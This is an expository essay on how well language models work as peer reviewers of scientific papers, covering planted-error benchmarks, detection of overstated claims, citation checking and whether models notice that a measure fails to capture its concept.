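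Гоменюк, a medical journalist, thinks authors should treat the models more like a spell-checker than a substitute for referees, because an error in an article doesn't prove that the study is fundamentally flawed. That is fair for one error the models found, a missing statement of ethical approval. It is much less convincing for another, a biased allocation of patients to treatments, because a trial with that flaw may not support any conclusion about the drug.

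### Lower scores on other tests

*FLAWS* (Xi, Rao and colleagues, 2025) tested whether models could identify an error in a scientific paper and say where it was. The best model found 39.1% of the errors. *FLAWS* appeared in November 2025, and only three months later the best models were finding five out of six errors in the CRED papers.

By the summer of 2026, the best systems found around 70% of the errors planted in mixed collections of papers. Nguyen and colleagues planted errors in papers from eight subject areas to test OpenAIReview and other systems. The best system found 71.6% of them, and pooling the findings of six models raised this to 83.3%. Litvak's results were similar. GPT-5.5 found 71 of the 100 errors in the psychology papers, Reviewer3 found 30, and all the systems together found 93.

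Pooling helps because different models miss different errors, but they also miss some of the same ones. If the eleven systems in Litvak's main comparison had missed errors independently, fewer than one error in a thousand would have escaped all of them. In fact seven in a hundred did, and all seven were omissions, where Litvak had deleted something from the paper instead of inserting a mistake. In one of the seven, Litvak removed the authors' disclosures about pre-registration (fixing the analysis plan in advance), along with their statement that they had reported all measures, manipulations and exclusions. Without these, a reader can't rule out that the authors tried many analyses and reported the best one.

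Refine.ink added more to the pool than any other service, even though five of the general-purpose configurations found more errors. It was among the best at finding faults in design, statistics and consistency, but among the worst on causal inference, generalizability and missing information. It cost $8.77 per error found, compared with about four cents for GPT-5.5. An editor who wants a second machine opinion should probably look for a system with different weaknesses from the first, rather than just pick the next one on the leaderboard.

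In an October 2026 study, Hamroun planted flaws in articles from top journals and had four models review them. The models found between 17% and 60.5% of the flaws. When they reviewed the original articles, without the planted flaws, they recommended major revision or rejection in 75.6% of the reviews.

That second figure shows how little an editor can learn from the models' overall verdict. Suppose half of a journal's submissions have a serious flaw, and the model recommends major revision or rejection for all of them. If it also does so for 75.6% of the sound papers, then only 57% of the papers it recommends against are flawed, hardly more than the 50% among all submissions. The original articles may well have had real problems, since top journals publish flawed work too, but a referee that objects to three quarters of the articles in the best journals still gives an editor little help in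 deciding what to publish.

| Published | Test | Papers | Best single system |
|---|---|---|---|
| November 2025 | Xi and colleagues | Scientific papers | 39.1% |
| June 2026 | Nguyen and colleagues | Eight subject areas | 71.6% |
| September 2026 | Willner and Yanagizawa-Drott | Policy evaluations, one error each | 99% |
| October 2026 | Rust's team | Clinical trials, 14 types of error | 96% |
| October 2026 | Hamroun | Articles from top journals | 60.5% |
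| November 2026 | Litvak | Psychology papers, ten errors each | 71% |

### Why the results differ so much

Researchers have tested a few of the possible explanations directly, by changing one feature of a test and keeping the rest the same. The evidence for the others comes from comparing different tests, which is less reliable because the tests differ in several ways at once.

The number of errors found depends most obviously on the model. On the CRED papers, newer models alone raised recall from 30% to 99%, and the 15 models that Rust's team tested were up to 43 points apart on the same task. Recent papers can report results from older models. In August 2026, *Do large language models scrutinise what they review?* (Alharbi, 2026) reported that Qwen2.5-VL-72B and Pixtral-Large-124B had found only 12.1% of the verified errors in conference submissions, but both were already well behind the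 leading models by then.

But newer models can't account for the whole gap. The best models of February 2026 found about 83% of the errors in the CRED papers, while the best ones that Litvak ran in March found 60% of the errors in the psychology papers. Newer versions also don't always do better. Claude Opus 4.6 found 59 of Litvak's errors in March, and Opus 4.8 found 52 in June. With only 100 errors, a difference of seven could easily be chance, but these results don't show the steady improvement that the CRED results might suggest.

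Detection also depends on what the user asks for. When Alharbi added one sentence telling the models to verify what they read, detection rose from 12.1% to 22.2%. Someone who asks for a review gets a summary, some praise and a handful of criticisms, much of which a model can produce without checking anything. For example, half of the reviews by models that had seen only the text described figures that Alharbi had not provided. When the models were given the figures, they found fewer errors and gave higher scores.

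The two models still missed 78% of the errors when the request included the extra sentence. But adding the sentence takes little effort and helps. The improvement also suggests that scores from tests where models are asked to look for errors will overstate how many errors they find when an author or editor casually asks for a report.

Models also do better on types of error that methodologists have already named and described, such as those in the CRED codebook and the 14 types in the medical papers. Both tests produced scores above 95%. Warnings about biased randomisation, for example, will have appeared many times in the thousands of textbooks and reporting guidelines in a model's training data. Human referees also caught that error more often than the others, so familiarity seems to help them too. Litvak's errors came from a list of 62 categories, but many were specific to one paper, such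 as the missing explanation of how its authors had calculated their main outcome.

The people who plant the errors decide how hard the test is. Litvak's first attempt failed because the errors were so basic that the models found practically all of them. Litvak then made the errors subtler over several rounds, mostly by deleting text. The final score of 71% therefore depends partly on when Litvak stopped, and a few more rounds might have made the score very low. This is a sensible way to build a benchmark for comparing models, since a test that every model passes can't rank them. But it makes the 71% score a poor guide to how many errors GPT-5.5 would find in an ordinary manuscript.

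Deletions are hard to notice because a model has to think of something that isn't there, such as a missing disclosure, whereas it can compare a wrong number with the other numbers in the paper. Litvak cites AbsenceBench, a test in which models see both an original document and an edited copy and have to say what was removed. They do badly even though, unlike a referee, they can see the original.

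Language models often help to create the planted errors as well as find them, which could bias a test in either direction. A model may plant mistakes that models easily notice, or it may be good at picking ones that other models will miss. Litvak worked with Claude throughout, but OpenAI's GPT-5.5 still did best, so there is no sign that Claude gained an advantage from helping to create the test.

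The effect of the number of errors per paper is harder to assess. Willner and Yanagizawa-Drott found that recall falls when a paper contains a second error, but the best models found nearly all the errors in the medical papers, which had 14 each. The most likely reason is that the medical errors were easier to find because they were familiar and mostly unrelated to each other. Additional errors therefore probably make hard errors harder to find but have little effect on easy ones.

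It also matters what counts as finding an error. Suppose someone plants an error in the remote-work paper by deleting the statement that the survey was done only once. One referee writes that "the causal claims should be treated with caution". Another asks when the researchers measured satisfaction, and whether they did so before anyone started working from home. Only the second has noticed what is missing, but a lenient judge might credit both. Litvak required a precise match and found that the first automated matching methods were too simple, so the scoring took a few rounds to get right. Litvak checked only some of the matches by hand.

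Mistakes by the judge matter more as scores approach 100%. If the judge wrongly rejects 3% of correct findings, a perfect referee will score 97%. If it wrongly accepts 10% of misses, a referee that finds 90% of the planted errors will score 91%. At this level, a difference of one or two points between models could come entirely from the judge's mistakes.

The number of comments a referee may make has a similar effect. GPT-5.5 without high reasoning made 704 comments on Litvak's ten papers, about 70 per paper, and matched 66 of the errors. Reviewer3 made 125 comments and matched 30. Systems that commented more generally found more errors. But with high reasoning, GPT-5.5 made only 512 comments and matched 71 errors, so making more comments isn't the only way to score higher. If a test counts every comment, a referee can score well by being thorough, but also by listing everything that could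 conceivably be wrong, and an author who gets 70 comments may never reach the important one.

Models may also find some planted errors from memory. If a model saw the original paper in training, it might notice that a sentence has changed without understanding why the new version is wrong. It might also have read about the errors themselves, since the *BMJ* experiment has been famous for years. Opus 5.5 did slightly better on the 2026 trials than it did overall, which is reassuring but not conclusive, because the new papers had the same 14 types of error and a model could remember the types without remembering the papers. Alharbi avoided the problem by using submissions to a 2026 conference, which took place after the two models' training had ended.

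Memory doesn't seem to explain the low scores either. Models have probably seen more of the articles in top journals than most other texts, which should have helped them in Hamroun's test. The explanation that best fits the evidence is that recent models do very well when asked to look for familiar types of error, while older ones do considerably worse when asked for a general review of a paper with subtle or unusual flaws. Nobody has yet run the same models with the same instructions on the CRED papers, the medical trials and Hamroun's articles, which would show how much each part of this explanation matters.

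### Planted errors and natural ones

Models probably find planted errors more easily than the real errors that editors care about. Someone who plants an error changes one part of a finished paper, and the rest still fits the original version. If they change the number of respondents in the remote-work paper from 800 to 700, a model can catch the error by adding the two groups of 320 and 480. But if the researchers had accidentally coded some office workers as remote, they would have calculated every average from the same faulty file. The paper's numbers would all agree with each other, so a model that read only the manuscript would have no sign of the error.

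People who plant errors carefully can avoid some of this by changing every passage that an error affects, but flaws that shape a whole study are harder to plant. Replacing a good measure of wellbeing with a bad one, for example, takes more than editing a sentence, because the choice of measure determines the data, the results and the discussion. Planted errors also have to be clear enough for a judge to mark them right or wrong, while many real disputes between referees and authors are about degree, such as whether a sample is too narrow for the conclusion.

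Overall recall also depends on the mix of errors. Litvak spread the planted errors evenly over the categories, but nobody knows how common each category is in real papers. A referee that finds 90% of arithmetic errors and 30% of omissions would have a recall of 60% on a test with equal numbers of both. Its recall would be 42% on real papers if they contained four omissions for every arithmetic error, and 78% if they had the opposite mix. Planted errors can therefore establish recall for each type of error, but not the overall recall an editor should expect on real papers.

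Litvak considers estimating the real mix of errors by running the best referees on a random sample of ordinary papers, counting the errors they report of each type, and dividing each count by the recall for that type. If referees find only a tenth of the errors of some type, each one they report would count as ten. Litvak concludes that this won't work yet, because there are types of error that no system finds, and a count of zero can't be scaled up. False alarms would also distort the estimates. If half of the reported errors of a rare type aren't real, dividing by recall scales up those false alarms too.

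Zhang and Abernethy (2025) instead collected papers that had been withdrawn from a public preprint archive and tested whether reasoning models could identify the critical problems in them. OpenAI's o3 did best. These errors occurred naturally, so the rest of each paper was written around them, and nobody chose how hard they would be to find. But withdrawn papers are an unusual sample, because somebody noticed the problem and the authors accepted that it was serious. The sample therefore excludes errors that nobody has noticed, which are the ones an editor should worry about most.

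## Can they tell when a claim goes further than the evidence?

A paper can contain an unsupported claim even if every number in it is right. To catch one, a referee has to compare the claim with what the data and design can show. Recent models are fairly good at noticing when two parts of a paper contradict each other. There is much less evidence that they object to an overstated conclusion when asked only for a review.

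### Kinds of unsupported claim

Authors of empirical papers can overreach in at least five ways:

- Causal wording for a correlation: "Breakfast raises grades", from a survey in which pupils who eat breakfast have better grades.
- Generalising beyond the sample: "People distrust strangers", from an experiment with 90 students at one university.
- Reading a null result as proof of no effect: "The training does not work", from a trial too small to detect a moderate benefit.
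- An abstract that goes beyond the tables: "The reform cut poverty", when the table shows a fall in one region out of four.
- A citation that doesn't support the sentence: "Quotas raise turnout", citing researchers who only asked voters whether they approve of quotas.

The title of the remote-work paper, "Remote work increases wellbeing", makes the first two mistakes, and the advice to employers depends on both.

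The researchers could easily make the other three mistakes too. Suppose 100 of their respondents have young children, and the 40 who work remotely are 0.3 points more satisfied than the other 60, with a standard error of 0.4. The researchers write that remote work "makes no difference to parents". But the 95% confidence interval runs from about −0.5 to 1.1, which includes both zero and the 0.5 points they found in the whole sample, so the data are consistent with either. If their abstract called remote workers "happier at work and at home", the tables would not support "at home", because the survey asked only about working life. And if they cited a trial that measured only how much remote employees produced, it would not support a claim about wellbeing.

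A referee can catch the first four from the manuscript alone, at least in clear cases like these. To catch the fifth, the referee also has to know the cited work or look it up.

### The experiment with altered papers

Dycke and Gurevych (2025) ran the most direct test in *Automatic Reviewers Fail to Detect Faulty Reasoning in Research Papers*. Using a counterfactual method, they broke the reasoning in a paper, left the rest alone, and compared an LLM referee's reviews of the altered and original versions. If the two reviews are equally favourable, they probably don't depend on the quality of the reasoning.

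They used 133 papers that leading conferences in artificial intelligence and language processing had accepted. They treated each paper as a chain in which the method produces results, the results support conclusions, and the conclusions add up to a main finding. OpenAI's GPT-4o-mini extracted this chain from each paper, broke one link and edited the text so that the new version still read smoothly. There were three kinds of edit:

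- Changing the finding. The model turned correlations into causes, reversed the direction of causal claims, or deleted the conditions attached to a claim. In one paper, a system that beat certain earlier ones now "outperforms all existing models".
- Changing a conclusion. The model added a result that the experiments had never produced. Where the authors had reported a 5% gain in accuracy, the altered version also claimed "an even greater improvement of 7%".
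- Changing a result. The model weakened or reversed a number but left the conclusion that depended on it. In one table, a consistency score of 0.907 became 0.807.

The first kind of edit could have turned an accurate title, such as "Remote work is associated with higher job satisfaction", into the title of the remote-work paper.

This gave 391 papers with faulty reasoning. Dycke and Gurevych also made 540 versions with harmless changes, such as British spelling instead of American, passive sentences instead of active ones, small language mistakes, or a different layout. Because an LLM's review varies somewhat whenever the input changes at all, they needed these versions to test whether faulty reasoning changed the reviews more than harmless changes did.

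They compared the reviews on three measures: the number of comments about the soundness of the research, the share of statements that were positive, and the overall score. When the reasoning is faulty, a good referee should write more about soundness, praise less and give a lower score.

They tested twelve set-ups. Most were general-purpose models (GPT-4o-mini, GPT-4.1, two DeepSeek models and Microsoft's small Phi-4) given either a generic request or the conference's own guidelines. The others were a program in which several agents discuss the paper and two models trained further on peer reviews. None of the twelve reacted significantly more to faulty reasoning than to harmless edits on any of the three measures.

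Dycke and Gurevych simulated a good referee to check that the method could detect one. The simulated referee paraphrased an existing review, and whenever the reasoning was faulty, it added a comment about the flaw and lowered the score. The method clearly detected this referee on all three measures.

But "no significant difference" is a null result, which does not prove that the referees "fail", as the title says. The simulated referee caught every flaw. A referee that caught one flaw in ten would change the averages only about a tenth as much, and the test might miss it. Dycke and Gurevych also report effect sizes as multiples of the ordinary variation between reviews, with 1.70 for the simulated referee and 0.13 for the best of the real ones. This makes it very unlikely that any of the twelve real referees caught most of the flaws and marked the papers down for them, but some may have caught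 a few.

The reviews also varied a lot even when the edits were harmless. Dycke and Gurevych found that reviews of the original papers and reviews of the harmlessly edited versions overlapped by 27% to 57% in the points they made, depending on the set-up. An extra sentence about overclaiming could easily go undetected amid so much variation, especially since nobody checked whether the reviews mentioned the specific flaw. Dycke and Gurevych measured average effects instead because a referee with a more serious objection may reasonably leave out a smaller one.

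Some of the edits were debatable too. Three researchers checked a sample and judged that 90% of the edits damaged the paper's soundness, but they agreed only slightly more than chance on this question (0.20, where 1 is perfect agreement). One ambiguous edit only added the word "significant".

Zhang and Abernethy reported that GPT-4o-mini could find around 40% of the errors in their collection of withdrawn papers. Dycke and Gurevych attribute the difference to the type of error. A model can spot a mistake in a well-known formula by recalling the correct version, but to judge whether particular results support a particular conclusion, it has to compare the two. This explanation is plausible, and it suggests that a high score on a mixed collection of planted errors is little evidence of how well a model detects overclaiming.

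### Do newer models do better?

Dycke and Gurevych published the journal version of their study in 2026, but the newest model they tested was GPT-4.1, from early 2025. Models have improved a lot since then on similar errors. Zubeldia and colleagues planted four types of error in papers. One type, "general issues", included results that didn't fit the methods, references to evidence that the paper didn't contain, and abstracts that contradicted the body. After a one-sentence request for a referee report, GPT-5.5 found 69% of these errors in machine-learning papers, Claude Opus 4.7 found 67%, and Gemini 3.1 Pro found 29%. The category also included typos, which a sensible referee might not report, so the rates for the serious errors are probably higher.

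References to missing evidence are close to the second kind of edit in the counterfactual experiment, so I expect GPT-5.5 to notice many of them. A causal verb in a paper about a correlation is harder to catch because no sentence in the paper contradicts it. The referee has to know what kind of design a causal claim needs and notice that the paper doesn't have it.

Xi and colleagues inserted errors meant to invalidate a paper's main claims, and even the best model missed most of them. Litvak included errors of causal inference and generalizability in the psychology papers, but the overall scores don't show how many of those each model found.

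Kim and colleagues asked experts to assess AI reviews of papers in *Nature* and its sister journals, and some were impressed. One expert thought Claude 4.5 was the best of the AI reviewers at analysing whether a paper's results supported its claims. On another paper, an AI reviewer pointed out that a comparison was trivial because adding COVID deaths guaranteed an increase. These comments show that models can catch an unsupported claim without a prompt about that specific problem, but not how often they do.

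The newest models may miss overclaiming because they focus on the appendix, while authors usually overclaim in the title, abstract and conclusion. *AI Reviews Are Biased Towards the Appendix* (2026) covers two recent models from OpenAI (GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.1 Sol) and two from Anthropic (Opus 5.5 and Sonnet 5.5). Almost all of them drew more than half of the weaknesses they listed from appendix material, and they tended to dwell on small statistical details and request more experiments. An editor who wants to know whether the conclusion goes too far should probably ask the model that directly and not rely on a general review.

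### Cautious and exaggerated wording

If a model doesn't check a claim against the evidence, the claim's wording may affect the score. In *Can Large Language Models Be Trusted Paper Reviewers?*, Li, Hu and colleagues (2025) added sentences to a paper's abstract and conclusion that exaggerated its contribution without giving any data. GPT-4o's average score rose from 85.8 to 88.4 out of 100.

This is weak evidence, because it comes from one paper, with each version scored only five times. The original scored 85, 85, 87, 87 and 85, and the exaggerated version scored 85, 92, 92, 85 and 88. A t-test on these scores gives a p-value of about 0.18, so the difference could easily be chance.

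Wang, Liu and colleagues (2026) ran a much larger test in *When AI reviews science* and got a different result. They took 100 submissions to a machine-learning conference, ranging from rejected to top-rated, and rewrote the key claims of each in cautious, neutral and bold language. Gemini 2.5 and GPT-5.1 then scored every version from 0 to 10.

| Wording, compared with the original | Gemini 2.5 | GPT-5.1 |
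|---|---|---|
| Cautious | −0.52 | −0.26 |
| Neutral | −0.03 | −0.07 |
| Bold | −0.10 | −0.24 |

Bold wording did not raise the scores. Wang and colleagues describe the bold versions as scoring nearly the same as the originals, but GPT-5.1 penalised bold wording almost as much as cautious wording. It may have detected that some of the bold claims went further than the evidence.

The penalty for caution is more worrying, since cautious wording is often the right correction for an unsupported claim. Wang and colleagues found that the penalty was just as pronounced for the top papers as for the rejected ones. Some of it could be fair, because writing that an experiment "may suggest" a result it firmly establishes understates the evidence. But then weak papers, which presumably have more claims that need hedging, should have lost less than strong ones.

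### Checking citations

Published papers often misreport the work they cite. *How Are Citations Wrong?* (Liu, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) mentions a meta-analysis of medical journals which found that 25.4% of citations misreported the source and 11.9% did so seriously. It also describes researchers who counted how many focus groups published studies used, and were later cited as recommending a number. When they checked 205 articles that cited their work, they found this kind of misreading in about half.

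To test whether models can catch such errors, Liu and colleagues built a set of 1,453 citations, each with the passage that was supposed to support it. About a third were correct. The models had to say whether the citation was correct and, if not, which of nine kinds of error it contained. One kind was over-generalisation, such as citing a source about Twitter for a statement about all social media.

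Liu and colleagues scored the models with F1, which combines precision and recall, and the average for telling correct citations from incorrect ones was 94.5%. The true figure must be slightly lower, because the same models scored only 78% to 86% on the correct citations, and even a perfect score on the incorrect ones would bring the average to at most 93%. That is still a good result, but nearly half of the incorrect citations had a passage with no evidence for the claim, and these were the easiest to recognise.

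The models did much worse at identifying over-generalisation, with scores from 28% to 53%. A low score may mean that they noticed the error but gave it the wrong label, or that they accepted the citation as correct. Only the second would matter much to an editor. The categories aren't always clear to people either. When two annotators labelled the same citations, their agreement (kappa) was 0.63 on one part of the collection and 0.76 on the other.

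The models' written reasoning suggests one cause of their mistakes. When a citing sentence contained a wrong name or a garbled technical term, they tended to correct it silently before judging the citation. This habit is useful in a chatbot, because users make typing errors, but a referee needs to judge the text as written. A model that reads "increases" as "is associated with" would make a similar mistake, though Liu and colleagues did not test that.

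In practice, the model also has to find the right passage. Zubeldia and colleagues planted misquoted and misattributed citations in papers and didn't give the systems the cited sources. In astrophysics papers, Skepthical, the program that always fetches the cited papers, found 47% of these errors, and no other system found more than 27%. Claude Code could have fetched the papers but never did. In machine-learning papers, several models did about as well as Skepthical without fetching anything, apparently because their training had covered the literature. In social science, a model is therefore likely to do better at checking citations of a famous article than of an obscure report, unless the program makes it open the source.

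Checking whether a cited source exists is a separate task. *GhostCite* (2026) reports that 13 models with online search judged whether references were valid with an average accuracy of 38%, worse than guessing. Only one model scored above 50%, and it did so by rejecting nearly every reference, including 88% of the valid ones. Searching a bibliographic database is a safer way to find invented references.

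### Claims that depend on an assumption

A reader can tell from the text of the remote-work paper alone that "increases" is unjustified. When a study is better designed, the text may not be enough to tell whether such a word is justified.

Suppose a company lets half of its offices work remotely and surveys everyone before and after. Average satisfaction rises from 6.5 to 7.2 in the remote offices and from 6.6 to 6.8 in the others. Economists would subtract the second change from the first to get 0.7 − 0.2 = 0.5 points. This method, called difference-in-differences, gives the causal effect only if satisfaction would have changed by the same amount in both groups without the policy. This condition is called an identification assumption. Nobody can observe what would have happened without the policy, so a referee has to judge whether the assumption is believable.

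A model can check whether the authors compared the two groups' trends in earlier years, gave the date the company announced the policy, and reported anything else that changed at the same time. But managers may have introduced the policy in offices where a popular new boss was about to start, and the authors may not have known this or may not have mentioned it. A specialist might suspect it from knowing how companies introduce such policies, and a model might too, but neither could confirm it from the manuscript. Even similar trends in earlier years aren't conclusive, because a small sample can hide a real difference.

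*Evidence-Grounded Auditing of Identification Assumptions in Climate-Policy Causal Evaluations* (Zhang, Xie and colleagues, 2026) introduces ARGUS, a program that checks only what can be judged from a study's text. For each of eleven assumptions and design requirements, it looks for relevant passages and uses GPT-4o to judge whether the reported evidence is adequate. If it finds no relevant passage, it gives no rating. It doesn't judge whether the estimated effect is real.

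The first test of ARGUS used a short invented study of an environmental policy, with one flaw planted at a time. ARGUS found 8 of the 11 flaws, and a keyword-matching program found 2. GPT-4o found all 11 when it was given the whole text, without the search for passages, and asked a separate question about each requirement. None of these methods falsely flagged the requirement that the planted flaw had violated when they checked the clean version.

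Real papers were much harder for ARGUS. Across 26 economics papers, it gave no rating in about 40% of cases because it couldn't find relevant evidence. Zhang and colleagues compared its ratings on five papers with labels that two annotators had agreed on. In 25 of the 33 cases it rated, ARGUS rated the risk higher than the annotators did. An editor could use the output of such a program as a list of questions for the authors, but the risk ratings would make many ordinary papers look worse than they are.

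Running a paper's code helps check whether its results can be reproduced. *FactReview* (2026) describes a program that does this before judging a paper's empirical claims. In a test on 300 papers, the program classified 79.2% of claims correctly. But the code for the company study would reproduce the 0.5 points whether or not the managers had picked the offices with the popular new boss.

### How often human referees object

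Dycke and Gurevych did not send their altered papers to human referees, so their result doesn't show that humans would have done better. In the migraine test by Baxt and colleagues, only about a third of the referees noticed the unsupported conclusions, but the rate in social science today could be quite different.

James, Xiao and colleagues (2026), in *RIGOURATE*, offer some indirect evidence. They had eight models rate more than 10,000 claims from the abstracts and introductions of machine-learning papers on a scale from 0 (fully supported by the paper) to 1 (clearly overstated). In a check on 30 claims, the ratings agreed reasonably well with those of two human evaluators. The models rated each claim once from the paper alone and again after reading comments by the paper's human referees.

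The referees' comments raised the ratings by only 0.028 on average. About half of the ratings went up and a third went down. If the referees had often pointed out overstated claims that the models had missed, the ratings should have risen more. So either the models had already spotted most of the overstatements that the referees complained about, or the referees mostly wrote about other things. Counting the comments that objected to an overstated claim would help distinguish these explanations.

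## Can they see that a measure does not capture the concept?

Authors can name a measure after a concept without showing that it captures the concept, and the rest of the paper may still look fine. Language models are good at judging whether a survey question belongs to a given concept. But nobody seems to have published a count of how many measurement flaws the models find when they referee whole papers, so we partly have to infer how well they do that.

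### Evidence that a measure works

An employer who uses a test to predict sales can compare the test scores with later sales. Researchers who measure anxiety, trust or wellbeing have no such standard to check their scores against. Cronbach and Meehl (1955) argued in *Construct Validity in Psychological Tests* that researchers should instead work out what their theory of the concept predicts about the scores, and then test those predictions.

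In Cronbach and Meehl's main example, a test correlates 0.50 with how much students' palms sweat when someone tells them they have failed a psychology exam. The test might measure proneness to anxiety, but it might also measure academic ambition, since ambitious students would sweat too. Cronbach and Meehl then imagine more results. The test correlates 0.68 with an established anxiety scale and 0.45 with fraternity brothers' ratings of how tense the students are. It has almost no correlation with social class or career aims, which makes ambition an unlikely explanation. Psychologists now call the correlations with other measures of anxiety convergent evidence, and the near-zero correlations with class and career aims discriminant evidence.

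Correlations can also put bounds on a measure's validity. Suppose researchers define creativity as independent of knowledge, but their creativity test correlates 0.40 with a test of arithmetic knowledge. Squaring this gives 0.16, so at least 16% of the reliable variation in scores does not reflect creativity. If the test also correlates 0.60 with a laboratory task that requires some creativity, Cronbach and Meehl tentatively put the share that does reflect creativity at 36% or more. The share is then between 36% and 84%, and reporting that range is more useful than calling the test valid.

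Another kind of evidence is the content of a scale's items (its individual questions), which should cover the whole concept and little else. Ten questions about work can't cover wellbeing, however good each one is. *Content Validation Guidelines* notes that researchers who study organisations check content less often than they use other validation methods.

Researchers can also use factor analysis to look for a few underlying dimensions that would explain the correlations between the answers. If a theory treats wellbeing as one thing, one dimension should explain most of the correlations. If the questions split into two groups, such as mood and satisfaction, two people with the same total score may have little in common.

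Finally, a study that compares groups needs measurement invariance, which means that the measure works the same way in each group. In a simple model, a person's answer to a question is:

answer = a + b × wellbeing + random error

The groups' average answers are comparable only if a and b are the same in both. Suppose that remote and office workers have the same average wellbeing, 6.6, and that b is 1 in both groups. Suppose also that remote workers think of the commute they no longer have when they rate their "working life", which adds 0.5 to their answers. The averages will be 7.1 and 6.6, as in the remote-work paper, even though there is no difference in wellbeing. Researchers who ask several questions can test whether one of them works differently in one group, but with a single question they can't tell a difference in a from a difference in wellbeing.

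### Why a high alpha is not enough

Many authors report only Cronbach's alpha, a statistic based on how strongly the answers to a scale's questions correlate. If the questions have equal variances, the Spearman–Brown formula gives alpha when the number of questions replaces the number of referees and the average correlation between questions replaces one referee's reliability. Alpha therefore rises with the number of questions, even if they are only loosely related. With an average correlation of 0.2, five questions give an alpha of 0.56 and twenty give 0.83.

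A high alpha doesn't even show that the questions measure one thing. A "wellbeing" scale might have five questions about job satisfaction and five about physical health. If questions on the same topic correlate at 0.6 and questions on different topics don't correlate at all, the average correlation is 0.27. Alpha is then 0.78, above the 0.70 that many researchers treat as acceptable, even though the total score adds up two unrelated things.

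Authors can also get a high alpha by asking nearly the same question several times, which narrows what the scale covers. Cronbach and Meehl warned that "high internal consistency may lower validity". Hommel and Arslan (2025) provide some modern evidence for this concern in *Language Models Accurately Infer Correlations Between Psychological Items and Scales From Text*. They trained a language model to predict the correlations between people's answers from the wording of the questions alone. In a pilot study, its predictions of the scales' reliability correlated 0.89 with the real values. If wording predicts reliability this well, a high alpha may partly reflect how similarly the questions are worded.

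### Questionable measurement practices

*Measurement Schmeasurement* (Flake and Fried, 2020) defines questionable measurement practices as decisions by researchers that raise doubts about the validity of their measures, and so about their conclusions. The term covers honest omissions as well as deliberate misrepresentation. Omissions are very common. Of 433 scales sampled from a leading journal of personality and social psychology, 40% had no reported source and 19% had no reported number of questions. In Many Labs 2, a large replication project, 34 of the 43 scales appeared to have been made up for the original studies, without evidence of validity.

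Authors who don't report such details can also choose the scoring that gives the best result. Flake and Fried calculate that a researcher can score a ten-question scale in 1,023 ways by adding up different subsets of the answers. Across 130 publications, researchers have used more than 150 ways to score one laboratory task for measuring aggression.

Researchers can also be misled by the names of scales. Psychologists use the term "jingle fallacy" for assuming that two scales measure the same thing because they have the same name, and "jangle fallacy" for assuming that they measure different things because their names differ. Grit may be an example of the jangle fallacy. In a large meta-analysis, measures of grit correlated 0.84 with measures of conscientiousness, a much older concept. The choice of scale can also change a finding. The correlation between loneliness and extraversion ranges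 from −0.44 to −0.19 depending on the scales.

A referee who wants to check a scale against earlier research may find little. Schimmack argues in *The Validation Crisis in Psychology* that the construct validity of many popular measures is unknown because few researchers have followed Cronbach and Meehl's advice. In such cases, a referee can point out that the evidence is missing, but can't establish that the measure is bad.

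### The single "wellbeing" question

The remote-work paper has one question, "How satisfied are you with your working life at present?". Flake and Fried suggest asking authors what their construct is, why they chose the measure, what exactly it was, how they scored it, whether they changed an existing scale, and whether they made up a new one. For this paper, a good referee might ask the following:

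| Question for the authors | Where to find the answer |
|---|---|
| What do you mean by wellbeing? | Manuscript |
| Why did you ask only about working life? | Manuscript |
| Did you write the question or take it from another survey? | Manuscript, or the questionnaire |
| Did you ask other questions about wellbeing? | Questionnaire |
| What did people answer just before this question? | Questionnaire |
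| Do the answers track longer wellbeing scales? | Earlier validation studies |
| Do remote and office workers understand "working life" in the same way? | Validation studies or new interviews |

The main problem is visible from the manuscript alone, because the title mentions wellbeing and the question mentions only work. This matters because remote work could make people's jobs more pleasant but their lives lonelier, in which case their wellbeing might fall while their answers improve.

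The questionnaire could reveal more serious problems. If the researchers asked ten questions about wellbeing and reported only the one with a favorable result, that result is much weaker evidence than its p-value suggests. If the wellbeing question followed a page about commuting, that page may have reminded remote workers that they no longer have to commute.

Earlier studies might show that answers to this question closely track longer wellbeing scales, which would weaken the objection to using a single question. If no such studies exist, the authors could ask a dozen workers from each group to think aloud as they answer. Cronbach and Meehl likewise recommend watching how people take a test to learn what it measures. If students get mathematics questions wrong because they misread them, a low score doesn't show that they are bad at mathematics.

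Another option is to replace "wellbeing" with "job satisfaction". That would fix most of the mismatch, but readers still wouldn't know whether the two groups understood the question in the same way.

### What researchers have tested

The closest tests concern individual questions. *Are LLMs better expert judges?* compares how eleven models, psychology students and academic experts rate the relevance of questions to a concept. Some were control questions that didn't belong. Panels of repeated answers from several models, including Gemini 3 Pro and GPT-5.2 Pro, identified these more accurately than the human panels did. But the control questions were obviously irrelevant, whereas a question about working life is close in meaning to wellbeing, so we can't infer much about the remote-work paper from this result.

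Models seem to have more trouble with finer distinctions. In *Navigating the Maze of Measurement*, models matched questions from gaming disorder and depression scales to the intended symptoms with a kappa of up to 0.90, and their overall ranking of the scales correlated 0.89 with that of experts. But they were unreliable at judging how well a scale covered each symptom, which is closer to a referee's task. The style of the questions may also matter. In *Comparing Human Expertise and Large Language Models Embeddings in Content Validity Assessment* (2025), graduate students did better on personality questions that described behaviour in detail, and the models did better on short ones.

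Language models can also detect misleading names. Wulff and Mata (2025) converted questions, scales and the names of concepts into embeddings, which are lists of numbers that place texts with similar meanings near each other. If two scales share a name but their questions are far apart, this may be a jingle fallacy. If their names differ but their questions are close together, it may be a jangle fallacy. An earlier version of the analysis, which they presented at a conference, covered 459 measures and more than 4,000 questions. A referee could use the embeddings to notice that a paper's "new" concept closely resembles an old one.

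Embeddings compare the meanings of questions, but meaning only partly determines how people answer. In Hommel and Arslan's pilot, the predicted correlations between individual questions correlated 0.71 with the real ones, so the predictions explained about half of the variation. The rest came from whatever the model could not infer from the wording, including chance. A model also could not detect from the wording that remote workers read a question differently, unless it had information about remote workers.

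Austin, Crawley and colleagues (2025), in *Using Generative Artificial Intelligence to Advance Hypothesis-Driven Scale Validation*, asked ChatGPT and Gemini to suggest other measures to check a scale against and to predict the correlations in advance. They found the suggestions useful. The task fits Cronbach and Meehl's approach to validation, and a referee could ask a model for the same kind of predictions and check whether a submission's authors had tested any of them.

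In all these studies, researchers gave the model a scale and asked about it directly. A referee has to notice the measure among everything else in a paper, work out what the authors meant by the concept, and decide whether any mismatch between the two is worth mentioning.

### Measurement flaws in whole papers

Litvak included construct-validity problems among the 62 types of error in the psychology papers, but didn't report how many of them each system found. The papers, errors and reviews are public, so someone could count. The count would be very small, because the 100 errors average fewer than two per type.

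The CRED benchmark's overall recall of 99% doesn't show whether models notice when a measure fails to capture the concept, because it combines many types of error. Willner and Yanagizawa-Drott also focus on claims that are either true or false, while a survey question can capture wellbeing to a greater or lesser degree.

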